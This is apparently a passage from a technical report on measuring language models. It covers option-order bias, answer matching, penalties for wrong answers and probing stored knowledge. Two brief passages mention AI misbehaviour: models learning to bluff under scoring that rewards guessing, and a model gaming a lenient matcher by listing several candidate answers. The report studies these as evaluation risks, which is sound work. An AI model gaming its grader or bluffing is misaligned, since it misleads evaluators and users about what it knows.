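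An item "flips" if reordering the options changes which option text the model chooses. The flip rate is the share of items that flip, and it can be calculated without an answer key. The radiator item flipped for Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small model from Microsoft, which answered A in all four orders. In the three orders where "heat" was not at A, "heat" still received 32 to 44% of the probability. The content therefore influenced the model, but its preference for A was stronger.

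### Why the spread of letters has two factors

Researchers often measure option bias by how unevenly a model chooses the answer letters across a whole benchmark. If a model chooses A for 34% of its answers and B, C and D for 22% each, the standard deviation of the four shares is 0.052. Ok and colleagues showed that this standard deviation is the product of two quantities.

Let k be the number of options and R the flip rate. Every item that does not flip contributes the same share, 1/k, to each letter. For any one letter, let g be its share of the answers on the flipping items. Its share s of all answers is then

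s = (1 − R)(1/k) + Rg

Subtracting 1/k from both sides gives

s − 1/k = R(g − 1/k)

Every letter's departure from an even share is therefore R times its departure among the flipping items. Taking the standard deviation (SD) across letters gives

SD(s) = R × SD(g)

The last term, SD(g), is the positional skew. It measures how unevenly the answers on items that flip are spread across the option letters, while R measures how many items flip.

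The same spread can come from very different behavior, as two invented models show.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Flipping items: share of answers on A | 40% | 70% |
| Flipping items: share on each other letter | 20% | 10% |
| Positional skew | 0.087 | 0.260 |
| Pooled spread | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| All items: share of answers on A | 34% | 34% |
| All items: share on each other letter | 22% | 22% |

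Letter counts alone don't distinguish these models, but reordering changes Model X's answer on three times as many items. In real results, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning) and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA (a logic test) had nearly the same spread but opposite combinations of the two factors.

The identity holds only if every option appears equally often at every letter. When Ok and colleagues used four random orders instead, the product was typically off by about a sixth.

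Accuracy limits the flip rate. With N items and k orders, a model gives Nk answers. If its average accuracy is A, then Nk(1 − A) of them are wrong. An item that flips has at least two different choices, and only one option is correct, so at least one of its answers is wrong. The number of flipping items therefore cannot exceed the number of wrong answers, and

R ≤ k(1 − A)

A model with 95% accuracy on four-option items can flip on at most 20% of them, and a model with 99% accuracy can flip on at most 4%. At 75% accuracy or below, the formula puts no limit on the flip rate.

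### What the two factors track

Across all model and benchmark combinations, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The correlation between positional skew and accuracy was only −0.33. The cap explains only part of the flip-rate correlation, which was still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy was too low for the cap to matter.

Flips were concentrated on items where the model's two leading options had similar probabilities in the original order. A randomly chosen item that flipped had a smaller gap between those probabilities than a randomly chosen stable item about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker but still clear among items that the model got wrong in every order, so the gap does not just reflect accuracy. This supports Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's suggestion that uncertainty makes models sensitive to order, although it does not prove that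 uncertainty causes the flips.

Positional skew depended more on letter preferences. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for each letter on 5% of the items and measured the skew on the rest. On items whose answers flipped when the options were rotated, the answers leaned strongly toward the letters the models were estimated to prefer. Because rotation changes an option's letter and position together, their experiment cannot show whether the models preferred certain letters or certain positions.

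### Two kinds of remedy

One remedy is prior correction, which estimates a model's preference for each letter and divides it out. PriDe, the version by Zheng and colleagues, assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's preference for that letter times its support for the option shown there. A full set of rotations pairs each letter once with every option, so the options contribute equally to each letter's average log-probability. Differences between these averages therefore reflect the model's letter preference. PriDe estimates this preference on a small sample of items and uses the estimate to correct the rest.

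In the radiator example, when "heat" was at D, the option at A had a probability of 0.68 and "heat" had 0.32. If the estimated preference favors A over D by more than 2.1 to 1, dividing the probabilities by that preference changes the choice to "heat".

The other remedy is to ask each question in one order and again in reverse, then multiply the two probabilities of each option. Ok and colleagues take it from *Unveiling Selection Biases* by Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024). With four options, reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C. Suppose a model multiplies its support for an option by 8 at A, 4 at B, 2 at C and 1 at D. Every option then gains a factor of 8, either from 8 × 1 at A and D or from 4 × 2 at B and C, so the preference cancels. If the model instead favors only A, by a factor of 4, the options that appear at A and D keep a fourfold advantage over those that appear at B and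 C.

Ok and colleagues compared the remedies on benchmarks with at least three answer options. "Accuracy range" is the difference between a model's highest and lowest accuracy as the letter holding all the correct answers changes.

| | No remedy | PriDe | Order and reverse | PriDe, then order and reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items that stop flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Items that start flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
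| Typical change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy range, in points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, in points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in share of items with the same wrong answer in every order, in points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

Combining an order with its reverse removes about a third of the flips, and fewer pairs of models change places in the ranking when the order changes. PriDe does about as well on the accuracy range, but it mainly makes the flips less lopsided, and nearly as many items start flipping as stop. A tester who wants a reliable ranking is therefore better off combining orders, alone or with PriDe.

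When the second remedy stops an item from flipping, the model tends to settle on its usual answer, whether or not that answer is right. It settled on a wrong option 39% of the time, and in nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was the one it had already chosen most often across the different orders.

Both remedies need the probability of each answer letter, which many commercial models do not provide. A tester can instead take a majority vote over all the rotations. The vote gives one answer per item, so its flip rate is always zero and does not measure how well the vote worked. With open models, a tester can also average the probabilities over four rotations, which raised accuracy by 5.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 3.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B in *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026).

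### How much of the problem remains

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight models 1,037 five-option reasoning and reading questions from the American law school admission test. The models answered each question twice, once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled, and reasoned before answering. For the six larger models, which Ku calls frontier models, 0.5 to 6.2% of answers changed between right and wrong. QwQ-32B had the highest rate, and the other five were at 3.1% or below. The rates for the two small models were 25% and 30%. These figures exclude changes from one wrong option to another.

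The last column of the table, calculated from Ku's counts, includes only the questions that a model missed at least once.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Results that changed | Results that changed, among missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 33% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 3.1% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.2% | 62% |
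| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.1% | 25.0% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 29.7% | 51% |

Much of the difference in consistency between large and small models therefore comes from accuracy, because a model that gets nearly every question right has few answers left to change. On the questions that were difficult for them, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B were no more consistent than the small models.

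Order may also have had little to do with the changes. Ku argues that the small models were answering partly at random because their gains and losses almost canceled out, but this is weak evidence, since a random shuffle moves the correct answer onto a favored letter about as often as it moves it away. A better test is to repeat each question with the options in the same order. When Ku asked each question five times this way, the two small models gave the same answer every time on only 45% and 35% of the questions. If five answers are not all alike, at least four of the ten pairs among them differ, so two repeats must disagree, on average, on at least 22% and 26% of the questions. Repetition alone could therefore account for most of the 25% and 30% change rates.

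Ok and colleagues made the same comparison for three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. Each model answered each question with a single letter. Each of the last two columns compares two answers to the same question.

| Model | Flip rate over four orders | Answer changed on repetition | Answer changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
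| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna's high flip rate overstates the effect of reordering, because the model also changed its answer to 16.8% of the questions when the order stayed the same, and four answers have more chances to differ than two. It was the only model for which reordering changed answers more often than repetition by more than sampling error, and the difference was about four percentage points. A tester therefore has to repeat one order to know how much of a flip rate is due to order.

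In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy range on MMLU for eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They conclude that larger models are much less biased, but the trend is uneven for direct answers without examples in the prompt. In that setting, the range was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, 12.1 for Qwen3-235B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2.

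Asking for reasoning had a clearer effect, reducing the range to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but it made no difference for GPT-5.2. Even with reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a range of 20.8 points in Chinese, so a tester who translates a probe needs to check the effect of order again.

Accuracy can stay nearly constant across orderings even when a model flips on many items, because gains on some items can cancel losses on others. In Hanna and Feng's tests on MMLU, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 22.5% of the questions, but the standard deviation of its accuracy across key positions was only 0.4 points. Reasoning evened out Llama-3.1-8B's letter preference, reducing the standard deviation of its accuracy from 5.6 to 0.8 points, but the model still flipped on more than half of the questions.

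Order also matters for decision models, which choose from a list in a single step without writing any reasoning. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten of these models, showing each item in as many orders as it had options. When an item counted as correct only if the model was right in every order, the models lost 13.5 to 64.2% of their average accuracy on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's decision model lost 2.2% on a task with four options and 55.8% on the same task with 151. Part of that increase comes from having to be right in more orders. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right in each order would be right in all four orders 96% of the time, but in all 151 only 22% of the time.

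Changing how the model processes the list can remove the effect of order. In the most successful method tested, each option is a separate branch with access to the question but not to the other options, so the model makes the same choice in any order. Applying this method to a finished model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, but training the model this way did not lower it. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used to test a closed model.

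### Bias in the weakest models

Very accurate models can change few of their answers when the options are reordered, but a weak model can be strongly biased toward particular letters. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, Qwen3-0.6B had an accuracy of 49%, and 15% of its answers would have had to move to another letter to make the letters equally common. After they compressed the model to four bits per weight, its accuracy fell to 35% and the share of answers that would have had to move rose to 53%.

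*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that among models that judge answers to questions about videos, only the weakest leaned toward earlier options, but models at every level tended to avoid the last one.

A weak model's bias is also easy to miss if a test compares only total accuracy. A model that always picks option A scores about 25% on four-option items before and after a random shuffle, but counting how often it picks each letter would show the bias.

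### Stable answers and knowledge

If a model chooses the same option in every order, its choice depends on the content of the options and not on their letters. A model with a firm misconception will still give the same wrong answer every time. Shuffling also doesn't remove cues in the wording, as Ovcharov points out, because they move with the options.

A model can choose the same answer in every order and still be guessing. Suppose two models guess on every item of a 100-item test with four options per item. One always picks A, and the other always picks the option with the most familiar words, which happens to be correct on 25 items. Over all four rotations, both have an accuracy of 25%. If the tester gives credit only for items answered correctly in every order, the first model scores 0 and the second still scores 25. This rule removes lucky guesses based on the letter, but the tester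 still needs some correction for those based on the content of the options.

A flip also does not show that a model knows nothing about the item. In two of the orders in which Phi-3-mini chose another option, it still gave "heat" 44% of the probability. A model that alternates between the key and one distractor has probably ruled out the other two options, whereas one that chooses a different option in each order may be picking the same letter every time. If several strong models alternate between the same two options, both may be defensible, and the tester should read the item before attributing the flips to the models.

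Four rotations are also only a sample of the 24 possible orders of four options. On the benchmarks where Ok and colleagues tried all 24, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the rotations alone. The rotations ranked the models almost the same way as the full set did, so they are good enough for comparing models. They are less reliable for judging whether a model's answer to a particular item is stable. About one in ten items that were stable under the rotations flipped under another balanced set of four orders.

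## Asking without options

A free-response item has no options, so option order and letter preferences can't affect the result and the model can't eliminate distractors, but the tester has to grade free text. Software that looks for the exact reference answer will mark "half a meter" wrong when the reference is "50 cm". In answer matching, a second model, the matcher, reads the question, the free answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Chandak and colleagues, who also trained the options-only classifier described earlier, compared answer matching with multiple choice and other grading methods.

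### Matching an answer is easier than judging it

A language model can also grade an answer without a reference, but it then has to work out whether the answer is correct, which can be almost as hard as answering the question. A matcher, which has a reference, often only has to recognize a paraphrase or convert a unit. Grading without a reference can be easier when a task has many right answers. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, a judge only has to look for a loop, while a matcher would need a list of every valid network.

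Chandak and colleagues measured how well each method's marks agreed with the truth, question by question. The plain percentage of agreement is misleading here. If a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = m² + (1 − m)²

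P_o is the observed share of agreements, and m is the average of the share of answers the grader marks correct and the share that are actually correct. π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. For the grader that accepts everything, m is 0.85, P_e is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B answered the hardest MATH problems, where software can check a free-form answer by fixed rules. The last column of the table follows from the formula. A method disagrees with the truth on a share 2m(1 − m)(1 − π) of questions, which is at most (1 − π)/2.

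| Method | Scott's π | Disagreement with the truth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 | 1% |
| Free answer, Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| Free answer, DeepSeek-V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 | 14% |
| Model accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 | 28.5% |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 | 37% |
| Most probable option, with no options in the prompt | 0.07 | 46.5% |

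DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as the smallest matcher, yet it graded much less accurately when it had no reference. The fourth method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its grades were wrong on more than a quarter of the questions. Testers should therefore compare results on single questions as well as totals.

In 85% of the disagreements under ordinary multiple choice, the model was right with options and wrong without them. Together with π and the free-answer accuracy of about 52%, this implies a multiple-choice accuracy of about 76%. Blind guessing among four options would have raised accuracy only to 64% and left π at 0.75, so the model must have used the options in other ways. For example, it can choose the option nearest to a rough result, which can turn a faulty calculation into a right answer. This tactic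 failed on a question about entropy, where Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose 3.2 J/K.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to multiple choice, because a matcher grades the same answer that the software checked, while the multiple-choice result comes from a new attempt at the problem. A model that solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next lowers π even if the options have no effect. Asking the model each question twice without options would show how much of the disagreement comes from this variation.

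The last method also did poorly in a later study. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, on every multiple-choice benchmark tested, choosing the most probable option gave much lower accuracy than letting the models write their answers.

### Checking the matchers against people

The answers in MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are often in words, so no simple rule can check them. Two of the researchers used web searches and calculators to grade about 800 free-form answers to questions from each benchmark, written by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They also judged whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer. Both graders approved 493 of the MMLU-Pro questions and 126 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

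On the approved questions, the larger matchers from DeepSeek and Meta agreed with a human grader about as well as the two human graders agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the judging errors made by DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini were wrong answers that they accepted. Multiple-choice results agreed least with the human grades.

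This is good evidence that matchers can replace people in comparing answers with a reference. It is weaker evidence that the resulting scores are right, because the human graders relied on the same reference answers, so a tester still has to check those answers. If a reference is wrong, the person and the matcher will both reject a correct answer, and a judge that accepts it will appear to be wrong.

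Two studies also tested this kind of grading. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) graded responses by majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each given the reference answer. In a sample of 200 responses, automatic scoring agreed with the majority of human graders 95.33% of the time, while pairs of human graders agreed 91.90% of the time. The automatic scoring also used fixed rules to read letter and true-or-false answers, so agreement on free answers alone may be lower. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), three models graded free answers to questions about the news. They disagreed mostly about heavily paraphrased answers in Russian and French, and about answers with long explanations around the main point.

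A tester can also check a matcher easily with answers whose grade is obvious. *SanSi* (2026) describes two such checks on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which accepted all 9,144 answers identical to the reference and rejected all 499 answers that the researchers had moved to a different question. These checks can expose a badly faulty matcher, but they do not show how well it handles answers that are nearly right.

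### Scores, rankings and costs

Models score lower when they have to answer without options. On the approved GPQA Diamond questions, Chandak and colleagues found drops of more than 20% across models, and the best model they tested reached 60%. A benchmark that is nearly saturated as a multiple-choice test can therefore still separate models once the options are removed. The news study asked commercial chatbots 150 questions, both with five options and with none, and found a similar effect, with GPT-5's score falling by about 15%.

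The ranking of models also changed. R1 Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout on GPQA Diamond. Several commercial models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, rose. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the companies had optimized these models for chat, where users don't supply options. With 126 questions, an accuracy of 60% on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points, so small changes of rank there mean little. However, the researchers found some changes statistically significant.

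The choice of matcher mattered much less. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B did not significantly change the rankings, and the researchers saw no sign that matchers favored their own answers. A tester can therefore use an open matcher, which remains available for later replications even if a company withdraws its commercial models.

Answer matching was also no more expensive than multiple choice. Testing 17 models on both benchmarks cost about the same with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. All the models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They typically solved the problem first and then looked for their result among the options. If it was not there, they started again or examined each option in turn. The shorter responses without options saved enough to cover the small cost of matching. There would be no such saving over a multiple-choice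 test in which the model answers with a single letter.

### The case for keeping options

Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?" Others have several good answers, and the reader needs the options to tell which one the author wanted. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate the roughly 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions, which left about 5,500 that seemed answerable without options. The human graders then approved 493 of a sample of 800. If that sample is representative, only about 28% of the benchmark would pass both steps.

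Filtering also changes the mix of subjects in the test. Questions with numerical answers pass the filter more often, so the share of science and mathematics grew while the share of law, psychology and history shrank. A model that does better on the filtered test may simply be better at physics. Chandak and colleagues avoided this problem in their main rankings by comparing both formats on the same questions.

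Dropping questions that can't be asked without options can reduce precision more than guessing does. In the earlier Fisher information example, 122 ten-option items gave as much information as 100 items without guessing. At that rate, 12,000 ten-option items give as much information as about 9,800 free-response items, far more than the roughly 3,400 that would pass the filter. This calculation assumes that free-response items have the same difficulty and discrimination, and that the model can't rule out any distractors. The extra precision also doesn't help if the options let models answer correctly without the relevant knowledge.

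A tester can narrow a question that has too many correct answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) gives the example "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?", which it revises to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The tester can instead keep the question and supply several reference answers, as *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) does for its short-answer items. But any list may be incomplete, and *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that this limits the quality of exact-match grading. A matcher can recognize new wordings of a listed answer, but not a correct answer that the list omits. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a grader that also receives relevant facts from Wikipedia, which it can use to accept correct answers missing from the references.

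Free answers also create a new way to cheat. Chandak and colleagues prompted their matcher to accept an answer with extra information or "additional possible correct answers", provided it covers the reference answer. A model could exploit this by listing five likely names instead of choosing one. The researchers did not test such tactics or the effect of training models to score well with the matcher. They suggest also publishing multiple-choice results, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

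The most important reason to keep options is that a model may recognize an answer it can't recall, so failed recall is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, as in the hazardous-biology tests. Options can also test a precise distinction that a free answer might leave vague, such as whether a country signed a treaty or ratified it.

Free answers are better evidence of what a model can tell a user who does not already know the answer. Multiple choice is more useful for claims about what a model does not know and for subjects where few questions have a unique short answer.

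### When an uncertain model should answer

A model can still guess when a question has no answer options. It has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and a fair chance when the answer is a small whole number. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) therefore describes a test that avoids yes-or-no questions and asks for short answers such as names, numbers and terms. A model may also guess at longer answers, though it will rarely be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

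The usual scoring rule encourages this. It gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by declining, so it should answer unless p is zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth could give partial credit. They argue that optimizing models for such tests teaches them to bluff.

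A penalty changes the best strategy. If an error costs t points and declining still scores 0, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p)t

This is positive when p(1 + t) > t, so answering pays only if

p > t/(1 + t)

If the model should answer only when its confidence is above a threshold q, the tester should deduct q/(1 − q) points per error. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kalai and colleagues give the same formula but list a penalty of 2, not 3, for the 75% threshold. The old exam rule that deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point on an item with n options sets the threshold at 1/n, so blind guessing neither gains nor loses points on average.

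Suppose two models each know the answers to 50 of 100 questions. The cautious one declines the rest, while the bold one guesses and gets ten of them right. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the bold model scores 60 and the cautious one 50. With a penalty of 0.25 per wrong answer, both score 50, because the threshold then equals the bold model's 20% success rate on its guesses. With a penalty of 1, the bold model's 40 errors reduce its score to 20.

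A model can only take the penalty into account if the prompt describes it, so Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence threshold there. The model's confidence must also be roughly accurate. If it assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 40% of the time, it will answer too often and lose points. A score with penalties therefore measures both the model's knowledge and how well it judges the reliability of that knowledge.

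### SimpleQA Verified and the F1 score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of obscure facts. Each question should have one indisputable answer, and responses are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found that the answer key was sometimes wrong and the questions were often repetitive. For example, 119 of the 4,326 questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and cases where sources conflicted.

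They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The original rule rejected 8,333, while the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same questions.

To find other weaknesses in the grading, they had a model grade each response ten times, and then they read the responses whose grades varied most. These included vague refusals and lists of possible answers. Under their revised rules, a response that mentions several candidates counts as an answer only if it finally commits to one. Otherwise it counts as not attempted and gets no credit.

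The main score, F1, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempts that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the smaller one. With N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, it simplifies to

F1 = 2C/(N + A)

This formula implies a confidence threshold for answering. One more attempt, with probability p of being correct, adds p to the expected number of correct answers and 1 to the number of attempts. It raises F1 when 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1) is greater than 2C/(N + A), so p must exceed C/(N + A), which is half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 56% gains from answering when it is more than 28% confident, but at an F1 of 20% the threshold is only 10%. F1 therefore does less to discourage guessing in weak models than in strong ones.

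The table shows four of the results from 2025, in percent. The last column gives the score with a penalty of 1, which is correct answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
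| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 | −41.3 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1, but Flash answers many more questions correctly, and Opus 4 scores far higher when errors are penalized. None of these scores shows which model knows more, because Opus 4 declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions and might have gotten some of them right.

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem when it runs the same questions. Since August 2026, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, it has told models that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asked for their best guess. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The new instruction reduced the average rate from 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested. It also reports plain accuracy instead of F1.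 This method compares what models can recall more fairly, but it does not measure whether they can recognize the limits of their knowledge.

Accuracy has risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The best score Epoch AI now lists is 94%, so the test has little room left to separate the strongest models. Some scores may also reflect exposure to the questions, which Epoch AI suspects for Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

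### AA-Omniscience and the price of an error

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, has a penalty of 1. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. A matcher sorts the answers into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The index is

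100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the reference is 24.8, scores 0, the same as declining to answer. Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, i/(p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not get fully right.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, scoring zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 answered more questions correctly (39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus), but its hallucination rate of 81% means it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly, for an index of about −10.

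Scores are now much higher, even though version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its index implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and its 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

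With a penalty of t points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 59 − 5t and Fable 5.1 about 68 − 22t, so Gemini 4 Carbon leads if the penalty is more than about half a point and Fable 5.1 leads if it is less. A similar trade-off appeared when Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the earlier version of the test. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% with the newer model, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Correct and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 percentage points, which left the index unchanged.

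No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. A wrong dosage can do far more harm than a missing one, while a wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session does almost none. If testers report the shares of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined answers, readers can apply the penalty that fits their use.

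## Knowledge a model holds but does not say

A free-response test gives a model no credit for an answer that it has stored but never writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this knowledge in three open models by using each model's internal computations to rank right answers against wrong ones. They found that this worked better than any of the scores they calculated from the model's output probabilities. Later studies support the idea that models store many facts they fail to produce, but also give reasons to doubt that such a ranking measures only stored knowledge.

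### Knowledge as ranking

A single answer can be right by luck or wrong because of an unlucky sample. Gekhman and colleagues therefore score many candidate answers to the same question, and define knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. With n₊ correct and n₋ incorrect candidates, this share is

W = (number of pairs where the correct answer scores higher) / (n₊ × n₋)

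The paper calls this quantity K, but this report uses W to avoid confusion with the score corrected for guessing. A tie counts as a failure. W is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0.5 for a random one.

One question in the study asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called B58. The table shows how three methods scored one correct and four incorrect answers for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

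| Answer | Chance of writing it | Chance of judging it correct | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| W | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The first two methods are external, because they use only the model's output probabilities. The first is to multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The second is to show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and take the probability it assigns to "correct". Gekhman and colleagues also tested a version of the first method that adjusts for answer length.

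The third method is internal and uses hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. A linear classifier multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct, using the same logistic formula as IRT. The researchers fitted the weights and the constant to labeled answers to other questions. In the example, the classifier gives even the right answer a probability below 50%, but W depends only on the order of the answers' probabilities.

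### Where the wrong answers come from

The test had about 1,700 questions per model, each about a person's spouse, a book's author, a musician's record label or a product's manufacturer. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because they are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. A second model compared these answers with the reference answer. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it.

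The distractors are therefore the model's own mistakes. Random wrong answers would be much easier to rank below the right one. Suppose a model has narrowed a novel's author down to ten names but has no idea which of the ten is right. The right name will rank above nearly all of 100 randomly picked authors, so W will be close to 1. But W will average 0.5 against the other nine names on the model's list. Almost any model would look knowledgeable with random distractors, for the same reason that models scored nearly 100% when Song and Park replaced distractors with city names.

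Distractors sampled from the model can still be easy. W counts each distinct answer once, however often the model produced it, and the published counts for the spouse questions imply more than 200 distinct answers per question. If the right answer scores higher than 198 rare, odd answers but lower than the two that the model usually gives, W is 0.99. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also report how often W is exactly 1, meaning that the right answer scores higher than every wrong one. A single mislabeled answer can change that result. When they checked the labels by hand, between 91% and 100% of the answers labeled correct were correct, depending on the relation.

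The pool also puts one of the external scores at a disadvantage. The researchers add a reference answer only when the model has failed to write it in 1,000 attempts, so a score based on the chance of writing an answer will almost always place the reference answer near the bottom. The score based on the chance of judging an answer correct does not have this problem. It was the best external score in every setting, and the researchers measured the gap against it.

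W is suited to comparing two scores for one model. It is a poor way to compare different models, because each model supplies its own distractors, so the wrong answers differ from model to model.

### How large the gap is

The classifier beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation, with a W that was 40% higher on average. The gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B, which implies about 49% for the third model, Mistral-7B.

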